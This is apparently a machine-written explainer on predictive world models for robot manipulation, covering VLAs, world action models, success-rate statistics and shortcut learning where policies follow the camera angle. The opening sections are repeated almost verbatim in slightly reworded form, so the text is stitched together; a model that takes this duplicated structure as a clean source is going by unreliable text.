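# Do predictive world models help robots generalise to new kinds of task?

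## Imitation, prediction and the kinds of generalisation asked of robots

In robot learning, engineers fit a robot's controller to data instead of programming its movements by hand. Usually, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. A neural network then learns to produce similar commands from similar images. Robots trained this way can fold shirts, pack fruit into bags and clear tables, but they do much worse at tasks nobody recorded for them.

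Many researchers now train robots to predict as well as to copy. The network has to estimate, from the current camera image, what the scene will look like a moment later. This idea is older than today's video generators. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on motor control that used "forward models" to estimate the consequences of a movement before it happens. Researchers hope that a network that can predict how cloth drags and how lids come loose has learned something about physical cause and effect, and that this will let a robot attempt kinds of task it never practised. Whether it does is still an open question, partly because robot experiments are slow and small, which limits the statistical evidence, and partly because researchers use "new task" to mean quite different things.

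### From copying to predicting

Take a robot arm with a gripper and a camera, standing at a table with some crumbs and a sponge on it. Someone types "wipe the table". The program that turns the images and the instruction into motor commands is the robot's policy. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write it as a probability distribution

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c),$$

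where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far, $c$ is the context (here, the instruction) and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Most current policies output a short run of future actions at once, known as an action chunk.

Imitation learning chooses $\theta$ to maximise the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h_t, c)$ over the recorded data, where $a^*$ is what the operator did. If the operator moved the gripper three centimetres to the left with the sponge in a certain place, training makes that movement more likely in that situation. The objective has no term for what happens to the crumbs, so a policy that reproduces the operator's strokes gets the same score whether or not its weights encode that a sponge pushes crumbs along.

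A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built by taking a network already trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces this approach to a system called RT-2. The web training helps mostly with meaning and less with movement. A VLA may well connect "the thing you would clean up a spill with" to the sponge, even if no demonstration used those words. According to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a VLA can carry a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned the face from the web and the carrying motion from robot data, but it fails to untie a shoelace if no robot data contained untying.

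A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. In its plainest form it captures forward dynamics, the mapping from a current state and an action to the next state. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, write this, and its counterpart, in terms of camera observations $o_t$:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = \mathcal{F}(o_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{a}_t = \mathcal{D}(o_t, o_{t+1}).$$

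Given an image of the table and the command "press down and move ten centimetres left", the forward model $\mathcal{F}$ should return an image with the sponge ten centimetres further left and a clean stripe behind it. The second function, $\mathcal{D}$, is an inverse dynamics model (IDM), which takes the two images and returns the command that leads from one to the other.

Some world models take an instruction instead of a motor command. A model that receives "wipe the table" and returns a video of a table being wiped has learned what tends to follow such an instruction, but it may not be able to show what would happen if the gripper pressed too hard or missed the sponge. Wang and colleagues include the ability to predict the results of different interventions in their definition of a world model for manipulation, though they also count passive video predictors that have been adapted to evaluate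 a robot's actions.

### World action models

A world action model (WAM) is a policy trained to predict both future observations and actions, usually on top of a pretrained video generator. Ye and colleagues, whose own WAM is called DreamZero, break the job into two factors. With the robot's joint readings left out for simplicity:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}, c) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}, c) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video}).$$

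A video predictor gives the probability of a future video, given the past images and the instruction. An inverse dynamics model gives the probability of the actions, given that video. Multiplying the two gives the probability of the video and actions together.

Most of this follows from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any joint distribution. The chain rule also allows the actions to come first and the video second, which gives an ordinary policy followed by a forward model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) presents both orders. The equation alone is therefore no reason to expect better generalisation.

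However, the right-hand factor omits the instruction $c$, which assumes that once the video of the sponge sweeping left is fixed, the words "wipe the table" add nothing about which motor commands to send. If this is right, the inverse dynamics model doesn't depend on the task, and a model trained on wiping should also work for ironing. Only the video predictor then has to handle what is new about a task, and it can learn from the enormous stock of ordinary video. I think this is the most appealing feature of the design, and it depends on where the data for each factor come from rather than on the algebra.

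## Imitation, prediction and the kinds of generalisation asked of robots

In robot learning, engineers fit a robot's controller to data instead of programming its movements by hand. Most of the data come from human operators, who steer the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. A neural network then learns to produce similar commands from similar images. Robots trained this way can fold shirts, pack fruit into bags and clear tables, but they do much worse at tasks nobody recorded.

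Many researchers now train robots to predict as well as to copy. The robot's network estimates from the current camera image what the scene will look like a moment later. This idea is older than today's video generators. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on motor control that used "forward models" to estimate the consequences of a movement before it happens. Researchers hope that a network that can predict how cloth drags and how lids come loose has learned something about physical cause and effect, and that this will let a robot attempt kinds of task it never practised. Whether it does is still an open question, partly because robot experiments are slow and small, which limits the statistical evidence, and partly because researchers use "new task" to mean quite different things.

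### From copying to predicting

Take a robot arm with a gripper and a camera, standing at a table with some crumbs and a sponge on it. Someone types "wipe the table". The program that turns the images and the instruction into motor commands is the robot's policy. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, write it as a probability distribution

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, c),$$

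where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions so far, $c$ is the context (here, the instruction) and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Most current policies for arms output a short run of future actions at once, an "action chunk".

Imitation learning chooses $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions probable. Training maximises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid h_t, c)$ over the recorded data, where $a^*$ is what the operator did. If the operator moved the gripper three centimetres to the left with the sponge in a certain place, training makes that movement more likely in that situation. The objective doesn't measure what happens to the crumbs, so a policy that reproduces the operator's strokes gets the same score whether or not its weights encode that a sponge pushes crumbs.

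A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built by taking a network pretrained on images and text from the web and training it further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace this approach to a system called RT-2. The pretraining helps mostly with meaning and less with movement. A VLA may well connect "the thing you would clean up a spill with" to the sponge, even if no demonstration used those words. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, give the example of a VLA that can carry a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because her face is in the web data and the carrying motion is in the robot data, but fails to untie a shoelace if the robot data contained no untying.

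A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change. In its plainest form it captures forward dynamics, the mapping from a current state and an action to the next state. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, write this mapping and its counterpart in terms of camera observations $o_t$:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = \mathcal{F}(o_t, a_t), \qquad \hat{a}_t = \mathcal{D}(o_t, o_{t+1}).$$

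Given an image of the table and the command "press down and move ten centimetres left", the forward model $\mathcal{F}$ should return an image with the sponge ten centimetres further left and a clean stripe behind it. The inverse dynamics model (IDM) $\mathcal{D}$ takes the two images and returns a command that leads from the first to the second.

Some world models take an instruction instead of a motor command. A model that receives "wipe the table" and returns a video of a table being wiped has learned what tends to follow such an instruction, but it may be unable to show what would happen if the gripper pressed too hard or missed the sponge. Wang and colleagues define a world model for manipulation partly by its ability to predict the results of different interventions, though they also include passive video predictors that have been adapted to evaluate a robot's actions.

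### World action models

A world action model (WAM) is a policy trained to predict both future observations and actions, usually on top of a pretrained video generator. Ye and colleagues, who built a WAM named DreamZero, break the job into two factors. With the robot's joint readings left out for simplicity:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}, c) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}, c) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video}).$$

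The probability of a particular future video together with particular actions equals the probability of that video, given the past images and the instruction, times the probability of those actions, given that video. The first factor is a video predictor and the second is an inverse dynamics model.

Most of this is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any joint distribution. The actions could equally come first and the video second, which gives an ordinary policy followed by a forward model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) presents both orders. So the equation alone is no reason to expect better generalisation.

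The factorisation, however, leaves the instruction $c$ out of the right-hand factor. This assumes that, given the video of the sponge sweeping left, the words "wipe the table" add nothing about which motor commands to send. If this is right, the inverse dynamics model does not depend on the task, and one trained on wiping should also work for ironing. The design is appealing because the video predictor, which then has to handle whatever is new about a task, can learn from the enormous stock of ordinary video.

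Engineers combine the factors in several ways. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes an "imagine-then-execute" design, in which one network generates the video and a separate IDM turns it into commands. Each can learn from its own kind of data, but an error in the video passes straight into the action. DreamZero instead trains a single network to produce both video and commands. Other designs use video prediction only to train the network. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that such policies need only produce actions once the robot is running.

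Video generators and modern policies usually produce their output by diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. In diffusion, a network learns to turn random noise into a clean sample by removing the noise step by step. In flow matching, training mixes a clean sample $z_1$ with noise $z_0$ to get $z_t = t z_1 + (1-t) z_0$, and the network learns to output the direction $z_1 - z_0$ from noise to sample. To generate a sample, the program starts from noise and follows the network's output in a few small steps. These methods suit robots because a task often has several good solutions, and sampling picks one instead of averaging them. For example, a robot can wipe a table from left to right or from right to left, but the average of the two motions would leave the sponge where it is. The same procedure works on video frames and motor commands, so a single network can generate both together.

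### Four ways for a task to be new

Training data for the wiping robot might be a few hundred recordings of one sponge on one white table. A situation is "out of distribution" if it is unlike that data, but the term is of little use unless we say how it differs. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by how they affect a policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the starting images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. Combinations of these give 22 finer axes. Four broader shifts are enough to describe most of the published disputes.

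| What is new | Example for the wiping robot | What happens to the correct motion |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The table is green, or the camera sits further to the left | It stays the same |
| Object | A stiff brush replaces the sponge | The strokes are similar, but grip and pressure change |
| Environment | Another kitchen, with a lower table and more clutter | The path has to fit a new height and new obstacles |
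| Task category | "Iron the cloth" or "untie the apron" | The robot needs motion and contact absent from its data |

A task category here is a kind of task defined by the motion and contact it needs, so swapping a carrot for a courgette does not create a new one. Gao and colleagues give the change from picking up a bottle to rotating it as an example for their "action verbs" axis, and that change arguably does create a new category.

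Success on one of these shifts is weak evidence of success on the others. To cope with a green table, the policy must produce the same output from a different input, which it could do by ignoring most of the image. That would not help it iron a cloth, which requires an output that no demonstration contained. Conversely, a robot might assemble a sensible ironing motion in the laboratory where it trained, then miss the iron after someone bumps the camera.

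Small changes of setting can make a robot fail even at a familiar task. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024), a shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, the same policy succeeded in 0 of 8 attempts from the same positions. If the true success rate were still 65%, eight failures in a row would happen about once in 4,400 tries, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The same thing happens in simulation. The VLAs OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ both score above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, but Kadam and Parsa report a test in which both fell to 0% when the objects were moved slightly from their training positions. A related benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, systematically varies the camera, lighting, layout, wording and other conditions.

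Papers also differ in what they mean by "unseen". Ye and colleagues define a task by the motion it requires and the type of object, so for a robot trained to fold red shirts, folding a black shirt counts as seen and folding socks counts as unseen. Their unseen tasks also include ironing and untying shoelaces, which are clearly new kinds of task, whereas folding socks is a borderline case. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, uses "unseen" for tasks absent from pretraining. Its main comparisons train the policy further on demonstrations of the task before testing it, so they measure how quickly a robot learns. A "zero-shot" test allows no training examples of the task or setting.

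### What prediction might add

The argument for prediction starts from how much a network can learn from each recording. Ye and colleagues point out that a video model learns from every consecutive pair of frames. Imitation also has a target at every time step, but that target contains less information. The action label for one moment of wiping is a short list of numbers about the arm, while the next frame shows the arm, the sponge, the crumbs and the corner of the tablecloth that has begun to bunch up. A network trained to predict the next frame is therefore corrected when it is wrong about the crumbs, unlike one trained only to copy actions.

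Tasks that look unrelated can also share physical regularities. Wiping, ironing and spreading butter all involve pressing something against a surface and dragging it. Cord bends in much the same way when a robot coils a cable as when it unties a shoe. In principle, a predictor trained on one such task has already learned part of what it needs for another, even though the two require different sequences of commands. This is a plausible inference about how such networks generalise, but it needs testing.

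Video predictors can also learn from footage, such as a video of a person wiping a table, that ordinary imitation learning cannot use directly because it contains no motor commands. According to Kadam and Parsa, GR-2, one of the earlier systems of this kind, trained on 38 million web video clips and then on about 40,000 robot trajectories. The robot data are still necessary to connect the predicted motion to a particular embodiment, meaning a robot body with its own joints, grippers and cameras. *Physical AI* notes that even methods that extract action-like codes from unlabelled video require this mapping.

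None of this guarantees that the predictor learns causes, because its training rewards any regularity that makes the next frame easier to predict. Suppose every recording of wiping came from a camera on the left, and every recording of stacking cups from a camera on the right. The camera angle would then indicate the task in the data without determining the right action. Relying on such a cue is called shortcut learning, and researchers have documented it in policies trained by imitation. A video predictor trained on the same recordings could also learn the shortcut and generate a wiping video whenever the view comes from the left, whatever the instruction. Pretraining on varied web video may reduce this reliance, since the cue does not hold there, but further training on a narrow robot dataset could bring it back.

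A model that predicts whole images may also have to model details irrelevant to the task. Zhang and colleagues list background changes, lighting, texture and sensor noise as examples. A loss averaged over the whole frame can reward the model more for rendering a wall well than for placing a fingertip correctly. Partly for this reason, some researchers predict a compact internal description of the scene instead of its pixels, although these predictions are harder to inspect.

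Another objection is that a robot may not be able to get the right action from a plausible video. The sponge looks much the same whether the robot presses lightly or firmly, but only firm pressure removes dried jam. Wang and colleagues warn that visually convincing predictions may get contact or object permanence wrong, or show motions that the robot cannot perform. Zhao and colleagues used the same inverse dynamics model to recover actions from recorded and generated video of LIBERO tasks withheld from training. The robot succeeded in 57% of attempts with recorded video, but in less than 1% with generated video and a single try. A WAM's predicted images can also be inconsistent with its predicted actions. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) measures this by executing the actions and comparing the resulting images with the predicted ones.

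Imitation learning can also use large, varied datasets. The Toyota team pretrained a policy on roughly 1,700 hours of demonstrations, using imitation alone and no video prediction, and then trained it further on individual tasks. They compared it with policies trained on only one task each. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining set, the pretrained policy was statistically better on 3 under ordinary conditions and on 10 under altered ones. The altered conditions were not new task categories, so the result does not settle the main question. But it does show that when a WAM beats a VLA, broader data may explain some of the difference, so a fair comparison has to train both on the same data.

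### Reading a robot's score

The usual measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. It scores a near miss the same as an attempt in which the robot never moved. Task progress, which some papers call task completion, gives partial credit by averaging the share of a task's stages that the robot completes. In one test in *OpenHLM* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, a robot gets two points out of three, or 67%, if its only mistake is setting a cola can down outside the mouse pad.

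Partial credit can show where a policy fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a pancake-serving policy that completed the whole task in only 4 of 23 attempts, yet picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake all 23 times. It failed only at moving the pancake from the pan to the plate. But partial credit can also overstate what a policy can do. If the scoring awards a point for reaching the object, a policy that reaches for the nearest object regardless of the instruction can earn that point. Ye and colleagues saw pretrained VLAs do this on unfamiliar tasks, and they attribute the VLAs' partial scores to it. Progress without completion is therefore weak evidence that a policy generalises to new kinds of task.

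Then there is the number of attempts. On 20 tasks whose verbs were absent from the training data, with two attempts at each, DreamZero succeeded in 22.5% of 40 attempts and two VLAs in 12.5% and 7.5%. Those percentages stand for 9, 5 and 3 successes. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, for which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives the formula: with $\hat{p}$ the observed rate, $n$ the number of attempts and $z \approx 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the endpoints are

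$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 9 successes in 40 this gives a range from 12% to 38%. For 5 it gives 5% to 26%, and for 3 it gives 3% to 20%. Overlapping ranges do not prove that two policies are equally good, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test on 9 successes against 3 gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is suggestive and no more. (The same trials put task progress at 49% for DreamZero against 31% and 33%, and there the two VLAs swap places.)

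More attempts make a measured success rate more precise, but slowly. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the margin of error near a 50% success rate at about 30 percentage points either way for 10 attempts and about 10 points for 100. Distinguishing a policy with a true success rate of 60% from one with a rate of 70% takes about 356 attempts with each, at the conventional 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories run that many on real robots. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, examined 113 papers on robot hands. Only 70 stated how many trials a reported rate was based on, and no two used the same criterion for success.

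That last point makes it risky to compare percentages across papers. The Toyota team say that they can raise or lower an absolute success rate by changing the task's difficulty, and that the informative figure is the difference between policies under the same conditions. They ran 50 attempts per task and condition on real robots, in random order, with evaluators who did not know which policy was running.

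The formula above also requires attempts to be independent, but the results of two attempts at the same task are related. A robot that cannot untie a shoelace will probably fail at it twice. To test whether a robot can handle new kinds of task, the number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts, so forty attempts at twenty tasks is closer to a sample of twenty than forty.

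## Robot policies that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

A robot policy can learn to choose its task from the camera angle and ignore its instructions. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) first tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot recordings that many groups collected independently. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three policies reached for a coke can instead. The training data contain both tasks, but the spoon task comes from a dataset called Bridge, and the coke task appears only in another, RT-1. Something in the scene led the policies to the coke task even though the spoon instruction was familiar.

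A test on a real arm shows more clearly that a policy can follow the camera angle. Xing and colleagues put a tissue bag and a snack bag on a table in view of two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of placing the tissue bag on a plate, all through the left camera, and 20 of placing the snack bag, all through the right. They then fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a VLA with extensive robot pretraining, on these recordings. When they asked for the snack bag but gave the policy the left camera's view, it placed the tissue bag. The policy had seen both bags, both instructions and both views in training. The test changed only the appearance of the task, by combining an instruction and a view that had not been paired in training.

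### Why separate datasets create the shortcut

A shortage of data doesn't explain this, since vision-language models, as Xing and colleagues point out, generalise well after training on fewer than a million images. They compared the opening frames of recordings in 27 of the pool's component datasets and found that frames from the same dataset look much alike, while frames from different datasets hardly overlap. Most of the datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks appear in more than one dataset. This happens because cameras and scenery are hard to move between recordings, so each group films a short list of tasks in one place.

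A small calculation shows how this ties the camera to the task. Let $u$ be the task (the instruction and the object's position) and $v$ the viewpoint. Entropy, written $H$, measures in bits how unpredictable a quantity is. A quantity with two equally likely values has 1 bit of entropy, one with four has 2 bits, and one with sixteen has 4 bits. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is how much knowing the viewpoint reduces the task's entropy.

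Suppose the training data consist of two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, and that task and viewpoint vary independently within each. Identifying the task in a random recording takes 1 bit to name the dataset, plus however many bits it takes to name the task within it. The same goes for the viewpoint, so

$$H(u) = 1 + \frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}, \qquad H(v) = 1 + \frac{H(v_1)+H(v_2)}{2},$$

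where the subscripts mark the two datasets. Each viewpoint occurs in only one dataset, so seeing it gives away the dataset. It gives away nothing more, because within a dataset the viewpoint is unrelated to the task. The mutual information is therefore exactly 1 bit. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a score between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (each determines the other):

$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

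with $C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$, the total variety inside the datasets.

If $C = 0$, each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, and the score is 1. This is roughly the experiment with the two bags, where the camera angle determines the task, so the policy can fit the data without using the instruction. If $C = 4$ bits, each dataset might have two tasks and two viewpoints, and the score is 0.5. The camera angle now narrows four tasks down to two, and the robot needs the instruction to choose between them. If $C = 16$ bits, each dataset might have sixteen tasks and sixteen viewpoints, and the score is 0.2. The camera angle still rules out half of the 32 tasks, leaving sixteen.

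The mutual information is 1 bit in all three cases. Even when each dataset is varied, the camera angle still identifies the dataset, but that information becomes less useful. A policy that must read the instruction to choose among sixteen tasks has little need for the camera angle, though this is a guess about how networks learn and the formula doesn't prove it. Adding more isolated datasets makes the problem worse because it raises the mutual information. By the same argument, 27 equally large datasets with nothing in common would give $\log_2 27 \approx 4.8$ bits.

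Removing the information that viewpoint and task share requires overlap between the datasets, such as the same task filmed from both viewpoints. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the score that falls to zero once both datasets cover the same tasks and viewpoints. The bound is wrong as stated because it ignores how often each task and viewpoint appears. Suppose one dataset uses the left camera 99% of the time and shows the first task 99% of the time, while the other uses the right camera and shows the second task at those same rates. Both datasets include both tasks and both viewpoints, but the viewpoint still provides about 0.86 bits of information about the task. The bound holds if each shared task and viewpoint is equally common in both datasets.

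When the image predicts the instruction in the training data, a policy can still learn to read the instruction, but imitation learning barely penalises it for not doing so. *APT* (2026) shows that if the image leaves at most $\epsilon$ of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy that ignores language has a training loss at most $\epsilon$ higher than the best policy that reads it. In the experiment with the bags, $\epsilon$ is zero. Ignoring instructions can also make little difference to success rates on ordinary benchmarks. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with them.

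Xing and colleagues analyse a simple linear model in which training initially pushes harder towards a feature the more the datasets differ on it. Images differ greatly between robot datasets, whereas the instructions mostly use similar phrases about picking up and placing things. If larger networks behave the same way, they will tend to learn the visual cue first, even when the instruction would work just as well.

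### Swapping the viewpoints

To test the account, Xing and colleagues used ten simulated LIBERO tasks in which the robot puts a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts. They divided the tasks into two datasets, gave each dataset its own range of camera angles, and swapped the ranges at test time. They trained three policies on this data: $\pi_0$, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction.

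When the two ranges of camera angles were narrow and far apart, all three policies failed every swapped test. Widening each range or moving the two closer together brought some successes. As variety increased, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to do the right one. More starting positions for the bowl also helped the two VLAs, but not Diffusion Policy, which received no language instruction to indicate which differences mattered. The researchers chose camera angles around the point where behaviour changed, so the experiment shows the direction of each effect but gives little evidence of how often robots in use fail this way.

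When the researchers increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoints, MiniVLA's success on the swapped tests fell to zero. The change had in effect turned two isolated datasets into ten.

The researchers tried two remedies on the real arm. One was to record a third object through both cameras, and the other was to redraw every training frame from the other camera's position with an image generator. Human evaluators scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise.

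| Training data for $\pi_0$ | Average shortcut score | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With redrawn viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

If each of the two swapped pairings had ten trials, as in the experiment with the bags, these rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 successes out of 20. Fisher's exact test then gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the third object and about 0.05 for the redrawn viewpoints, which is borderline. Adding the third object is the more interesting remedy because it leaves the original correlation in place. If all four combinations of object and camera are equally common, the normalised mutual information falls only from 1 to 0.4, yet the evaluators saw no shortcut behaviour, so a few recordings that contradict the cue may be enough to prevent it.

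A third remedy was to cut objects out of the training images and paste them into each other's scenes. The average shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation. For this remedy, Xing and colleagues report only how often the robot went for the wrong object, not whether it completed the task.

### Causal confusion

The problem is older than VLAs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions very well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the policy itself brakes. With the dashboard hidden, the same network learns to watch for pedestrians.

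More information can make a policy worse, and the usual test on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem. De Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous move in a corner of the screen in the game Pong. A policy trained on these screens made fewer errors on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played the game.

To fix this, they trained one network that can ignore any subset of its inputs, then found which inputs to ignore by running candidate policies or asking an expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that they demonstrated this method in simplified settings, with the misleading cue added by hand. A camera angle also differs from a brake light because the robot's own actions don't produce it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) nonetheless groups the two problems together, and observes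 that each problem in the group has so far needed its own fix or costly help from an expert during training.

### Scrubbing visual cues

Recording new data is expensive, so some researchers change the training procedure instead. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) repeated the LIBERO experiment with two tasks and a wider range of VLAs. When the viewpoints were swapped, $\pi_0$ never succeeded, and in 99% of attempts it moved towards the bowl position that matched the camera angle.

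Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that tries to guess the task from the policy's image features alone. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classifier's error and $w$ sets its weight. The classifier learns to reduce its error, but training reverses the sign of this signal before it reaches the image features, which therefore change in ways that make the classifier fail. The policy is left with a visual cue that keeps shifting and an instruction that stays the same, so it comes to rely on the instruction.

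Over three training runs, this raised $\pi_0$'s average success on swapped viewpoints from 0% to 48% and cut the shortcut rate from 99% to 0%. Success on the original pairings barely changed, from 70% to 69%. The method was less reliable for the newer $\pi_{0.5}$. It failed in one of three runs, and average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. On a real two-armed robot, where both the colour of a cup and the background indicated the task, one small VLA's success on swapped cues rose from 0% to 100%.

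These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose $w$ for each model partly by success on the swapped tests, which someone with only the training data couldn't do. The method also needs task labels, and they tried it only with pairs of tasks.

Fragmented data make a shortcut available, but Xing and colleagues' comparison of models shows that the choice of network affects whether a policy uses it. SmolVLA, a small VLA, showed no shortcut behaviour on data that produced it in $\pi_0$, although it completed only 10% of the swapped attempts. When the researchers replaced its pretrained vision-language network with the one from $\pi_0$, it became prone to the shortcut.

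A policy can respond to its instructions and still go to the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs by moving objects in LIBERO scenes and, separately, by requesting different objects in unchanged scenes. Three of the VLAs followed the scene and went where the original task would have taken them. The other three, all from the $\pi$ family, used the new request as a cue for a location and mostly went to where the requested object had stood during training.

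In $\pi_{0.5}$, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new place, but the arm usually did not reach there. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct connection from the instruction to the action, leaving only the route through the image, correct reaches rose from 29 to 64 out of 200. When they blocked the route through the image instead, correct reaches fell to zero. So the policy had located the object, but a memorised association between words and places overrode that information.

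### Does predicting the future remove the shortcut?

Predicting what happens next might make a policy attend more to objects and contact, and less to the camera's position. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They expected ordinary prediction to fail, because a predictor can also learn to rely on the camera angle. Their method, DILL, has the policy predict features of the future that stay the same when the camera, lighting or background changes.

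DILL first trains a video encoder, a network that turns a short clip into a list of numbers. The training data are about 158,000 robot recordings, which software alters by shifting the viewpoint, replacing the background, changing the light or adding noise. For a batch of $B$ clips, let $z_i$ be the encoder's output for one altered version of clip $i$ and $z_i^+$ its output for another. The encoder minimises

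$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^+)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k^+)/\tau)},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when each clip lies closer to its own altered copy than to the other clips, so the encoder has to keep what happens in the clip and discard how it looks. A second encoder learns the opposite. It gives similar outputs to different clips with the same alteration, and so captures the "visual domain".

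The VLA then jointly learns to imitate the operator's actions, predict the first encoder's output for the next stretch of video, and keep its features of the current image statistically unrelated to the visual domain. It uses both the prediction and the current features to produce actions. The prediction depends on the image and the instruction but not on a proposed action, so DILL is not a forward dynamics model.

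Kim and colleagues tested the method on all ten LIBERO tasks from Xing and colleagues, five filmed from the left and five from the right. They also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Training | Success, original views | Success, swapped views | Did the other view's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Imitation with altered images | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Altered images, predicting ordinary video features | 76% | 0% | 65% |
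| DILL without the constraint on current features | 60% | 44% | 6% |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| Full DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The successful versions all use training that explicitly separates the content of a scene from its appearance. The encoders learn this separation from the altered images, but a policy that merely trains on those images doesn't learn it. Imitation with the altered images succeeded in 2% of swapped attempts, and predicting ordinary video features brought that back to zero. Prediction doesn't explain the gain either, since the version of DILL without it did at least as well on swapped attempts as the full method. Prediction does seem to help with carrying out the task, as success on the original views was 66% with it and 50% without.

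The result for altered images needs qualifying because those images came from other robot datasets, and the policies then learned the LIBERO tasks from unaltered recordings in which camera view still correlated with task. Xing and colleagues redrew the recordings of the tested tasks, which breaks the correlation directly, and reached 55% on a real arm with plain imitation.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on a real robot. They filmed demonstrations with red targets from the left and blue targets from the right, then swapped the views. Imitation alone succeeded in 29.7% of attempts, DILL in 80.2%, and a variant that matched features of the present instead of the future in 83.3%. On three other tasks with altered scenes, predicting the future beat matching the present by about five percentage points, but the reported error ranges overlap.

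DILL's headline figure, 69.1%, comes from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) built by changing seven things: the layout of objects, the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the noise in the image. Camera changes include moving it up to twice as far away or swinging it around the scene. From 40 LIBERO tasks, they generated 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most of a set of existing models could solve, and kept 10,030. They sorted these into five levels of difficulty by how many of four reference models succeeded. None of the seven changes creates a new task category, so a high score shows that a policy can cope with new conditions for tasks it has practised.

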